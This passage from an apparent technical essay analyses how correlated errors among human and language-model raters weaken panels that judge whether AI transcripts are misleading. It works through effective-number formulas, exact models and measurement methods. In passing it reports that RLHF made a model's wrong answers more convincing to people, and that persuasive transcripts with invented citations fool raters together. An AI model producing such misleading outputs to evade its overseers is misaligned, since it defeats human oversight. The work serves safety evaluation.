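| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The effective number of raters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many the team adds, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part of their errors, which has variance ρσ². Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the same formula to a panel of nine language models and finds them equivalent to about two independent judges.

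Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a normal model for combining dependent opinions and found that the result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on the precision of dependent sources tend to be "remarkably low".

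Kahn gives an example with two experts who start from a prior of 50% and put the probability of an event at 70% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is 88%, higher than either expert's, because each has found separate evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the combined probability is 76%, between the two estimates, because the experts have seen nearly the same evidence. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Kahn assumes the experts are slightly overconfident and reduces their log-odds by a tenth for the first figure but not the second. With the same reduction, the second would be 74%.

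Kahn also simulated ten experts with error correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and scored several ways of combining their forecasts with a rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. When the errors were independent, a method that assumed independence scored as well as one that estimated the correlation. The scores of the method that assumed independence fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence makes the log-odds 5.5 times too large, so a justified probability of 75% becomes 99.8%. Simple averages of the experts' probabilities scored poorly when the correlation was low, but at 0.5 they did about as well as the method that estimated the correlation. An average is never more extreme than the most extreme expert, which is roughly right when the experts mostly repeat each other.

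### Three grades of 4

In the running example, a grade of 4 has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If three raters all give a transcript a 4 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3.5³ ≈ 43, which raises the credence from 10% to 83%.

With an error correlation of 0.5, the three raters count as 1.5 independent raters. The ratio is then 3.5 to the power of 1.5, about 6.5, and the credence is 42%. The same calculation gives 72% for ρ = 0.1 and 54% for ρ = 0.3, so even a small correlation makes a difference. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact for normally distributed signals, and grades from 1 to 5 aren't normally distributed.

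To see how good the approximation is, we can compare it with a model that treats the grades exactly. Suppose that half the time, whatever the true state, all three raters share one reading of the transcript and give the same grade. The rest of the time, they read it independently. Any two raters' grades then have an error correlation of exactly 0.5. The probability of three 4s is:

If misleading: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.35³ = 0.196

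If not misleading: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10³ = 0.0505

The likelihood ratio is 3.9, and the credence is 30%. That is barely more than the 28% that a single 4 would justify.

Zhang and Martinez use another exact model with a single correlation, the beta-binomial, in which ratings are correlated because transcripts differ in how they strike people, not because raters copy each other. Here, each transcript has its own probability of getting a 4 from any given rater. This probability averages 35% for misleading transcripts and 10% for the others, and varies between transcripts just enough to give a correlation of 0.5. Three 4s then lead to a credence of 35% that the transcript is misleading.

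| Raters who all give a 4 | Independent errors | Formula, ρ = 0.5 | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.5 | Shared reading, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 58% | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52% | 42% | 28% |

With two raters, the exact models give the same update. If each rater gives a 4 with probability p, the probability that both do is p² + ρp(1 − p), which depends only on p and ρ. With three or more raters, the update also depends on how often whole groups of raters err together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine.

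In the shared-reading model, the third 4 lowers the credence that the transcript is misleading. Two raters who have both given a 4 have probably shared a reading. This is more likely if the transcript is not misleading, because independent raters would rarely both give such a transcript a 4. The third rater therefore gives a 4 with probability 92% if the transcript is not misleading and 83% if it is.

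In the same model, three 5s give a credence of 42%, while two 4s and a 5 give 89%, because grades can differ only if the raters read the transcript independently. A team shouldn't take this literally, since real raters who share a misreading would still sometimes differ by a point. But it shows that ρ alone doesn't determine the update. The team also needs some idea of how its raters come to share errors, for example whether they all lean slightly the same way on most transcripts or all misread a few in the same way.

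The effective number also depends on what the team wants to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured one panel of 32 language models in several ways, using three sets of items that many people had labelled. When they counted each judge as right or wrong, the panel was worth about two independent votes. As an estimate of how people's answers were divided, it was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Its errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. Li and colleagues prove that greater variety doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. In one construction, four judges become more varied while their average moves further from the human answers.

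### Unanimity that is too good to be true

A rare shared error can greatly weaken the evidence from a unanimous verdict. *Too good to be true* (2016) studies witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased so that every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and then falls, and with ten it is lower than with three. Witnesses at a fair line-up sometimes make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers suggests that the line-up is biased.

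The same thing can happen to a team that flags transcripts. Suppose that 1% of transcripts, misleading or not, get a flag from every rater, perhaps because the instructions mistakenly require a flag for any mention of a medicine. On the other 99%, raters flag independently at the usual rates of 65% for misleading transcripts and 15% for the rest. The team's credence that a transcript is misleading rises from 10% to 31% after one flag and 70% after three unanimous flags. It then drops to 58% after five and 21% after ten.

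The error correlation in this example is only about 0.05 for transcripts that are not misleading, and less than 0.01 for those that are. With a correlation of 0.05, the formula would make the ten flags equivalent to almost seven independent ones and put the credence above 99.9%. So a low average correlation doesn't make it safe to trust a large unanimous panel. The example exaggerates the effect, however, by assuming that all misleading transcripts are equally hard to spot. If some are so blatant that everyone flags them, unanimity will also be common among misleading transcripts and will be stronger evidence.

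Kohli had a panel of nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items instead of 9.1%. Some of the 9.1% may be items on which people were divided. Unanimity was still useful evidence, because the panel's majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

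### When a rater deserves negative weight

If raters differ in skill, the best weight for a less skilled rater can be negative. In that case, when this rater thinks a transcript is misleading, the team should become less confident that it is.

Let two raters' signals both have a standard deviation of 1, with an error correlation of 0.6. The stronger rater's signal averages 1 for misleading transcripts and −1 for the others, while the weaker rater's averages 0.4 and −0.4. For two raters with equal variances, Kahn's model makes each one's weight proportional to their own signal strength minus ρ times the other's:

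Stronger rater: 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76

Weaker rater: 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.20

To see why, suppose the stronger rater's signal is 1. If the transcript is misleading, this is their average, so there is no sign of an error and the weaker rater's expected signal is 0.4. If the transcript is not misleading, the stronger rater's signal is 2 above their average of −1. The weaker rater probably shares part of that error, which raises their expected signal to −0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. A high signal from the weaker rater therefore fits a shared false alarm better than a misleading transcript.

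From a prior of 10%, a signal of 1 from the stronger rater alone would raise the credence to 45%. If the weaker rater's signal is also 1, the credence is 39%. If it is −1, the credence is 69%, because the stronger rater's signal was 1 even though the error the two raters tend to share was probably lowering it.

Economists also have to account for correlated errors when they combine forecasts. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the less accurate of two forecasts gets negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. Both forecasts then tend to miss in the same direction, the worse one by more, so the best estimate lies on the opposite side of the better forecast from the worse one. For example, if the worse forecast's errors have twice the standard deviation of the better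 one's and the correlation is 0.8, a worse forecast of 13 and a better forecast of 10 combine to give 9.

In practice, a team has little to gain from negative weights. In the example with two raters, weighting the weaker one correctly adds only about 6% to the average evidence from the stronger one alone. The weight is negative only if ρ is above 0.4, the ratio of the two signal strengths. If the team estimated ρ as 0.6 from twenty transcripts with the same true state, the standard error would be about 0.14, so the true value could easily be below 0.4.

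Radchenko and colleagues find that estimated weights are most unstable when forecasts are highly correlated and similar in accuracy, and that setting negative weights to zero often improves the combined forecast. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, report that weights adjusted for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, partly because the weights are unstable. Kohli found that weights based on the judges' correlations did better than a majority vote in one data set and worse in another.

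Giving the weaker rater no weight is also much better than treating the two raters as independent. A team that assumed independence would give the weaker rater a positive weight, and the combined score would separate misleading transcripts from the others less well than the stronger rater's signal alone.

### When the pattern of agreement is evidence

The normal model assumes that raters' errors are related in the same simple way on every transcript. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the more flexible Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. This model gives each pair of raters a "coupling", a number that is positive if the two tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to.

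In one example, three annotators answer a yes/no question with a prior of 50%. Annotator 1 votes no, and annotators 2 and 3 vote yes. A method that uses the exact rates at which each annotator votes yes when the true answer is yes and when it is no, but assumes independence, gives a 96.8% probability that the true answer is yes. The correct probability is 3.8%.

We can find the source of the error by taking the votes one at a time. The last column uses the true probability of each vote, given the votes in the rows above it.

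| Vote | Likelihood ratio for "yes", assuming independence | Correct likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 votes yes | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Annotator 3 votes yes | 0.26 | 0.0026 |
| Annotator 1 votes no | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| All three votes | 30 | 0.04 |

Annotators 1 and 3 usually vote against the truth, so a yes from annotator 3 is evidence for no. Annotators 2 and 3 rarely vote yes together, which makes that evidence much stronger when annotator 2 has also voted yes. In that case, annotator 3 votes yes 34% of the time if the true answer is no, but less than 0.1% of the time if it is yes. Given those two votes, annotator 1's vote adds almost nothing, although on its own it would favour yes by more than 8 to 1.

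Annotator 2 should also get negative weight. On its own, a yes vote from this annotator favours yes by almost 14 to 1, but given the other two annotators' votes, whatever they are, it makes yes less likely. The example is extreme because two annotators are usually wrong and the combination of votes occurs on fewer than one item in 200. It proves that ignoring correlation can reverse a confident conclusion, but not that this happens often.

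The couplings in that example are the same whichever answer is true. If raters' errors are more correlated in one case than in the other, the amount of agreement becomes evidence in itself. Balasubramanian and colleagues' first theorem describes an extreme case, in which every judge votes yes half the time whatever the true answer, so no single vote carries any information. For K judges, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to:

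exp(βS² / 2K)

Here S is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, and β measures how strongly the judges align. When β is below 1, a large panel splits almost evenly. When β is above 1, the panel settles on a lopsided majority, equally likely to be yes or no. At β = 1.5, for example, about 93% of a very large panel votes the same way.

Now let β be below 1 when the true answer is no and above 1 when it is yes. A lopsided vote then reveals that the answer is yes, even if the majority voted no. With enough judges, a method that measures how lopsided the vote is will almost never make a mistake. A method that assumes independence never moves from its prior, however many judges vote, because it uses only the information in individual votes, and here they carry none. The second theorem extends the result to judges who are each better than chance. When the true answer is yes, such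 a panel sometimes votes heavily for no, and a method that assumes independence treats this as overwhelming evidence for no.

A safety team could face a milder version of this problem. In the running example, 5% of the grades for misleading transcripts are 1s. Suppose most of these 1s come from transcripts that cite an invented study so convincingly that every rater believes it, and that such transcripts make up 4% of the misleading ones. The probability that five raters all give a misleading transcript a 1 is then about 4%. If a transcript is not misleading, each rater gives it a 1 with probability 0.4, and if their errors on these transcripts are independent, the probability of five 1s is 0.4⁵, or 1%. Five perfect grades would therefore raise the credence that the transcript is misleading from 10% to 30%, whereas a team that assumed independence for all transcripts would lower it to less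 than 0.001%.

The result depends heavily on how raters treat honest transcripts. If a fifth of those are so plainly honest that everyone gives them a 1, the five 1s lower the credence to about 2%. This is more believable but still higher than the 1.4% a single 1 would justify.

Modelling these patterns can help when there are enough data. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their models with six language models as judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate.

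| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same couplings for both true answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Separate couplings for each true answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

On relevance and toxicity, most of the improvement came from allowing for correlation, and letting the correlation depend on which of the two answers was true added two percentage points. The full model estimates 43 numbers for six judges, compared with 13 under independence, and the researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items. A team with a few hundred transcripts would have much less data for estimating those numbers.

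### Correlation also distorts the estimated error rates

All the calculations above take the raters' error rates as known. If the team estimates these rates from the grades alone, shared errors can also distort the likelihood ratios for a single grade.

Zhang and Martinez asked seven language models to judge whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times for each item, under three prompts and on two sets of items. In each of the 42 resulting settings, they estimated the judge's error rates with a relative of the Dawid–Skene model that assumes independence, and compared the estimates with error rates calculated from human labels. The statistical model's 95% intervals for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers never contained the human-based figure. It also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. If a judge repeats the same mistake ten times, assuming independence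 makes that consistency look like evidence of accuracy.

On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the beta-binomial version did much better, and its 95% intervals contained the human-based figure about 90% of the time. The distortion should be smaller for a human panel, because grades from different people probably share fewer errors than repeated answers from one language model do. It would still make raters look more accurate than they are. The team would then overstate the evidence twice, by giving each grade too large a likelihood ratio and by multiplying the ratios as if the grades were independent.

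## Where does correlation between raters come from, and how can it be measured?

Correlated errors can greatly weaken a panel's evidence, so a team needs a rough idea of how correlated its own raters' errors are. Knowing the causes can help with this estimate. Some causes affect everyone who reads a transcript, while others affect only raters with the same background, tools or information.

### Causes that affect every rater

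Raters' judgments of a transcript can be correlated because they all read the same words. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) present a model in which judges rely on cues, which are observable signs of whatever they are judging. For a transcript, the cues might include a confident tone and the number of citations. In the model, the correlation between two judges depends on how correlated the cues are, how many cues there are, how sharply the judges distinguish between cues, how the judges weight them, and how reliable the judges are. Broomell and Budescu find that the correlation between cues is central.

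Suppose one rater goes only by tone and another only by citations, and that the two cues correlate at 0.6 among honest transcripts. The raters' impressions of those transcripts then also correlate at 0.6, even though the raters rely on different cues. If half the variance in each rater's grades is random error, the correlation between their grades falls to 0.3. Careless raters' errors are therefore less correlated than those of careful raters. A panel with a high effective number of raters can still be poor, because that number is measured in units of one panel member, and a careless member's grade is weak evidence.

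Raters' errors can also be correlated because some transcripts are harder to judge than others. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the medical equivalent, in which every test for a disease may be less sensitive when the disease is mild. Suppose half of the misleading transcripts are blatant and half are subtle, and every rater flags 90% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Each rater flags 65% overall, as in the running example. Even if the raters' errors are otherwise independent, they have a correlation of 0.27, because a transcript that one rater missed was probably a subtle one.

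A persuasive transcript can fool most of the people who read it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly, made a model's wrong answers more convincing. The study showed people the model's answers to reading questions and programming problems from before and after this training. For a team looking for misleading transcripts, this is the most worrying cause of correlation, because the more deceptive a transcript is, the more raters will miss the deception together.

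Outside knowledge can protect a rater from such errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier, more optimistic research on people checking the work of AI models in *Confirmation bias*. They found that people's success probably came partly from knowledge that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and raters who can't check a claim for themselves all have to rely on the impression they get from the same transcript.

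Raters on one panel usually also share a rubric. *Investigating Judge Local Independence*, a note on the Rasch model, points out that it may be unclear whether judges should act as independent experts or merely code data. If a rubric settles nearly every decision, agreement among five raters mainly shows that they applied the rubric, including any mistakes in it, consistently.

### Causes that affect only some raters

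Raters on one panel can share errors that differ from those shared by another panel, even when both follow the same instructions. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, studied 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had graded from 1 to 5. One crowd worker's grades correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the crowd workers' average correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07 with the experts' average, depending on which quality of the summaries they were grading.

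The crowd workers' grades varied with the article being summarised, so they weren't random, but they hardly varied with which of 16 systems wrote the summary. The experts' grades did vary by system. A team comparing the systems would have to treat most of what the crowd workers had in common as shared error. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of this error or claim that the experts were right. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of expertise.

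The experts graded twice, and saw their colleagues' first grades before the second round. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Some experts may have noticed real mistakes, and others may simply have moved towards their colleagues' grades. In either case, the three experts' second-round grades are not independent.

Raters differ in how much they copy from each other. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) planted false errors in lists of translation errors, then asked raters to revise the lists. On average, the raters removed most of the planted errors, but a minority often accepted them. Showing raters each other's work would therefore create correlation mainly among the more trusting ones.

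An AI assistant can also correlate the ratings of people who never see each other's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. People often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, although they failed attention checks about as often as people without suggestions. Scoring the language model against the assisted labels raised its measured performance. A safety team would have the same problem if its raters used an assistant that shared the blind spots of the model under test.

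The type of help raters get affects how much they rely on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an assistant for checking facts in AI-written sentences. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Search results can still mislead everyone who sees them, but each rater at least has to draw their own conclusion.

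Language models that act as raters can share more sources of error than human raters do. *JABER* (2026) lists several features that can sway them, including response length and presentation order, and notes that common training data can make their errors more alike. The extreme case is one model grading the same item repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between such grades on their balanced set of items, so ten grades from one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent grades.

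### Measuring correlation on transcripts of known status

To measure these correlations, a team needs transcripts of known status, such as ones with planted omissions. It then checks how often each pair of raters makes a mistake on the same transcript. If two raters each make errors at a rate e, the correlation between their errors is:

ρ = (share of transcripts that both get wrong − e²) / [e(1 − e)]

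The correlation between two raters' yes/no errors, ρ, is called the phi coefficient. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts that are known to be honest, and each wrongly flags 15. If their errors were independent, they would flag about two of the same transcripts. If they flag six of the same transcripts, ρ is (0.06 − 0.0225)/0.1275, or about 0.29. The overlap could easily have been four or eight by chance, which would have given 0.14 or 0.45, so 100 transcripts are too few for a precise estimate from one pair. With grades from 1 to 5, the team can correlate the grades themselves.

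The team should measure error correlation separately for misleading and honest transcripts. In the running example, raters are wrong about 35% of misleading transcripts and 15% of honest ones. If the team mixed equal numbers of both kinds, two raters whose errors were independent within each kind would appear to have an error correlation of 0.05, because both would make more of their mistakes on the misleading half.

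With more than two raters, the team averages the correlations over all pairs and uses the average as ρ in the effective-number formula, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Alternatively, the team can arrange the correlations in a table with one row and one column per rater and 1s on the diagonal, then divide N, the number of raters, by the table's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue measures the strongest pattern of shared error in the panel. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, it equals 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so both methods give the same effective number.

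Error correlations differ between pairs of raters when only some raters share a cause of error. Suppose three of six equally good raters use the same AI assistant. Each pair among those three has an error correlation of 0.6, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. The average correlation over the 15 pairs is 0.12.

| Method | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|
| Formula with the average correlation | 3.8 |
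| Eigenvalue version | 2.7 |
| Best possible weighting of the six raters | 4.4 |

The formula gives the value of the panel if the team weights all six raters equally. The team can do better by giving each of the three assistant users a little under half the weight of each other rater. The eigenvalue version is never higher than the formula, and here it is too low because it discounts all six raters for a pattern of error that affects only three. A large gap between the two still suggests that the correlation is concentrated in one group.

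### Nine language models worth about two votes

Kohli's test of nine language models from seven companies is the most thorough published measurement of this kind. The models were scored on 1,000 items against the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation over the 36 pairs of models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The eigenvalue version of the calculation gives 2.16, so no single group of models was responsible for this result. On three other sets of items, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones.

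The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had the same error rates but independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. All nine were right on 290 items, so 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

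In Kohli's results, about half of the mistakes on the 51 items came from models labelling two sentences contradictory when people did not, which suggests that a shared habit causes some of the correlation. Having the same developer mattered little. Pairs from one company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair (0.60) was an Anthropic model and a Google model. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

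Item difficulty seemed to explain little of the correlation. When Kohli sorted the items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent raters. With ten levels, it accounted for 13.5%. These figures probably understate the role of difficulty, because an item that people find easy can be hard for language models.

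More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem. The Dawid–Skene model was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. The model gives the most weight to raters who agree with the others, and here much of that agreement was shared error. On another data set, the model did slightly better, at 89.5% compared with 88.7% for the majority vote.

### How correlated are people's errors?

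Kohli also estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three of the data sets, and suggests that the severe lack of independence is specific to language models. Solving the effective-number formula for ρ gives error correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16 for people, though these figures are probably too low because of how Kohli obtained them.

The data record how many of the 100 people chose each answer but not who chose what. Kohli therefore drew ten labels at random for each item from those totals. Because the draws for an item are independent, two simulated people can make the same mistake more often than chance only if some items divide people more than others. The method captures correlation from shared difficulty, but it can't detect correlation between particular people, such as two who trained together and make the same mistakes.

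Scoring people against their own majority also hides any error that most of them make. Suppose 20% of people misjudge each of 90 transcripts, and 80% misjudge each of ten others that are unusually persuasive. The true error correlation is 0.17, and ten people are worth about four independent raters. If the team takes the majority's answer as the truth, it will count the 20% who judged the persuasive transcripts correctly as wrong, so every transcript will appear to have a 20% error rate. The estimated correlation is then 0, and the ten people appear to be worth ten independent raters.

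*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that adding people to a panel substantially improves the panel's match with the average human rating, while adding language models improves it only modestly. This is good evidence that people's opinions vary more than the models' do, but errors that people share can't be detected by comparison with the human average.

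The study by Jain and colleagues is a better test, because separate, high-quality raters had already labelled each of its 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. A single unassisted crowd worker was right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five or six workers was right 80.6% of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

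We can estimate the correlation that would explain this shortfall. Assuming five workers per sentence, ρ would be about 0.27 if sentences varied smoothly in difficulty, as in the beta-binomial model, and the five workers would be worth 2.4 independent ones. If instead the workers sometimes all shared one reading and otherwise judged independently, ρ would be about 0.62. We can't tell from the majority's accuracy which figure is closer, and the higher-quality raters may have shared some of the crowd's errors. Still, both figures are well above 0.16, so a team has reason to doubt that human errors are nearly independent.

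### Why the grades alone can't reveal it

Without transcripts of known status, a team may be unable to estimate ρ from ordinary grades. Accurate raters with independent errors can produce exactly the same grades as less accurate raters who err together, so the full set of grades can be as ambiguous as a simple agreement rate.

Suppose half of all transcripts look misleading and half look honest. Each rater correctly reports how a transcript looks 90% of the time, and these errors are independent across raters. In one version, a transcript's appearance is always accurate, while in the other it is wrong for one transcript in five, because some misleading transcripts look honest and some honest ones look misleading.

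| | Appearances always right | Appearances wrong for one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that all three raters flag | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Transcripts that exactly two flag | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy of each rater | 90% | 74% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.53 |
| Credence after three flags, from a prior of 50% | 99.9% | 80% |

No statistical test on the raters' flags can tell the two columns apart, even with more raters or transcripts, because both predict the same flags for a panel of any size.

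Medical statisticians often face this problem when they estimate the accuracy of several tests for a disease without knowing who has it. They use latent class models, a family that includes Dawid–Skene. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that these models give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence if they assume the wrong pattern of dependence between tests. With few tests, measures of model fit may not reveal the mistake. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. This matters for safety teams because few of them have more than ten raters per transcript.

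The bias can be large in real data. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a survey that asked 954 graduates, in three ways, whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. The true answers came from university records.

| Question | Graduates with such a grade who denied it, from records | Same figure, estimated from the answers alone |
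|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or an F? | 26% | 2% |
| Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59% | 45% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25% | 1% |

Graduates who denied a bad grade once probably tended to deny it again. A model that assumes independent errors treats those consistent denials as evidence that the grade never existed. Spencer shows that, under fairly general conditions, such models overstate the tests' accuracy, because they in effect divide cases into the two classes that make the tests look most accurate.

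Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general result for yes/no judgements by language models, and the same mathematics applies to people. If errors can depend on each other in any way, the judgements are compatible with any share of positive cases from 0% to 100%. This is because every pattern of flags could be exactly as common among misleading transcripts as among honest ones, in which case the flags wouldn't help distinguish them. Assuming that misleading transcripts get at least as many flags as honest ones doesn't help, because the two could still get equally many.

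The team can recover some information by testing raters on transcripts of known status, which sets limits on the raters' accuracy. In the running example, 10% of transcripts are misleading and raters flag 20%. If the team knows only this flag rate and that raters flag at least 65% of misleading transcripts and at most 15% of the others, Chen and colleagues' bounds put the share of misleading transcripts between 6% and 31%, however the raters' errors are related.

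When the data alone can't give a definite answer, a team can also get one by assuming more about how errors are related. Zhang and Martinez prove that if a single correlation describes the errors, as in their beta-binomial model, then five ratings per item are almost always enough to estimate it along with the error rates, whereas four are not. But their model would fit the three-rater example perfectly with ρ = 0 and 90% accuracy, even if appearances were misleading for one transcript in five.

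A team can't reliably spot shared errors by reading the raters' comments, either. Five raters may give different explanations for passing a transcript but all rely on the same invented citation. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that sees only a set of reports can in general tell repetition of one piece of evidence from independent confirmation. Bara also tested a program that groups similar reports by language-model agents to estimate how many separate sources the reports draw on. Changing the style of the reports changed the estimate by about 1.4 sources, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

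The residuals of a Rasch model, the differences between the actual grades and those the model predicts, can reveal some of the correlation between raters. If two raters' residuals are correlated, those two share something that the rest of the panel doesn't. An error that every rater makes doesn't show up as correlated residuals.

Cases with known answers are therefore the most dependable remedy, and the team may not need many. According to a US National Institutes of Health summary of Albert and Dodd's later work, knowing the true status of even a small percentage of cases makes accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Those cases have to resemble the rest. If the team plants only crude omissions, it will learn nothing about raters' errors on persuasive ones.

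### How much data full knowledge would take

A single average correlation leaves out how whole groups of raters err together, and that pattern can change the update. Learning the full pattern is rarely practical because, without further assumptions, the team would have to learn how common each possible set of grades is among misleading transcripts and among honest ones. Five raters using a five-point scale can produce 5⁵ = 3,125 sets of grades, and ten raters can produce nearly ten million.

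Lin and Chen (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, prove that there is no general shortcut. They consider n experts, each of whom can receive m different signals, and ask how many past cases with known outcomes someone needs in order to combine the experts' forecasts almost as well as possible. If ε is the acceptable average squared error relative to the best method, the number of cases needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as:

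mⁿ⁻² / ε

With five possible signals, each extra expert multiplies this by five. If the experts' signals are conditionally independent, a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² is enough (ignoring slowly growing factors), however many experts there are. These results describe how fast the requirement grows, not how many transcripts a particular team should label. They explain why teams have to simplify, for example by assuming that all pairs of raters have the same correlation. Kohli's estimate of the effective number, which uses only the average correlation, stabilised after 200 to 300 items.

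### Deciding when the correlation is unknown

A cautious team can look for a rule that works tolerably well whatever the correlation is. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) finds the rule with the best guaranteed result when the team knows how accurate each source is but nothing about how the sources are related. If there are two possible states and two possible actions, that rule is to use the best source and ignore the others.

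They illustrate this with patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough is worth ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient on average. Treating anyone who has a cough or lacks a fever would be worth 8.75 if the symptoms were independent given the disease. But in the least favourable case, every Covid patient without a fever also has a cough, so treating those without a fever as well adds no Covid patients and as many flu patients as possible. The combined rule is then worth only 7.5, while the cough rule is worth 8.5 however the symptoms are correlated.

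A safety team taking the same approach would choose its most accurate rater in advance and follow that rater's flags. This is usually too cautious, because the guarantee covers patterns of error that the team has no reason to expect. The approach is also specific to a choice between two actions. When de Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, designed for flu, the best guarantee comes from using the cough to decide on one treatment and the fever to decide on the other. Similarly, a safety team could rely on different raters for different decisions.

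Reporting the credence for several values of ρ is more informative. The next table does this, using the effective-number formula and the usual prior of 10%. The last column gives the value of ρ at which the credence falls to 50%.

| Grades | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | Credence reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 4s | 83% | 72% | 54% | 42% | ρ = 0.36 |
| Five 4s | 98% | 91% | 66% | 47% | ρ = 0.46 |
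| Three 5s | 96% | 91% | 76% | 62% | ρ = 0.72 |

If the team investigates any transcript that is more likely than not to be misleading, three 5s justify an investigation at every correlation in the table. Three 4s justify one only if ρ is below 0.36, and the evidence on human panels doesn't show whether it is. The team could measure its own raters' correlation more precisely or get a different kind of evidence about the transcript, such as a check of its citations. Two more 4s from similar raters would raise the threshold for ρ only from 0.36 to 0.46.

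The range of ρ should start above zero, because Kohli's estimates for people imply a ρ of about 0.1 even though they miss the errors that most people make. It should extend to at least 0.5 if the raters share an AI assistant or can't check the model's claims. The formula also gives somewhat higher credences than the exact models when a panel is unanimous. If the team estimated its likelihood ratios from grades alone, it should recalculate them for each value of ρ, because its estimates of the raters' accuracy depend on ρ.

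## How do rated transcripts support a claim about the whole model?

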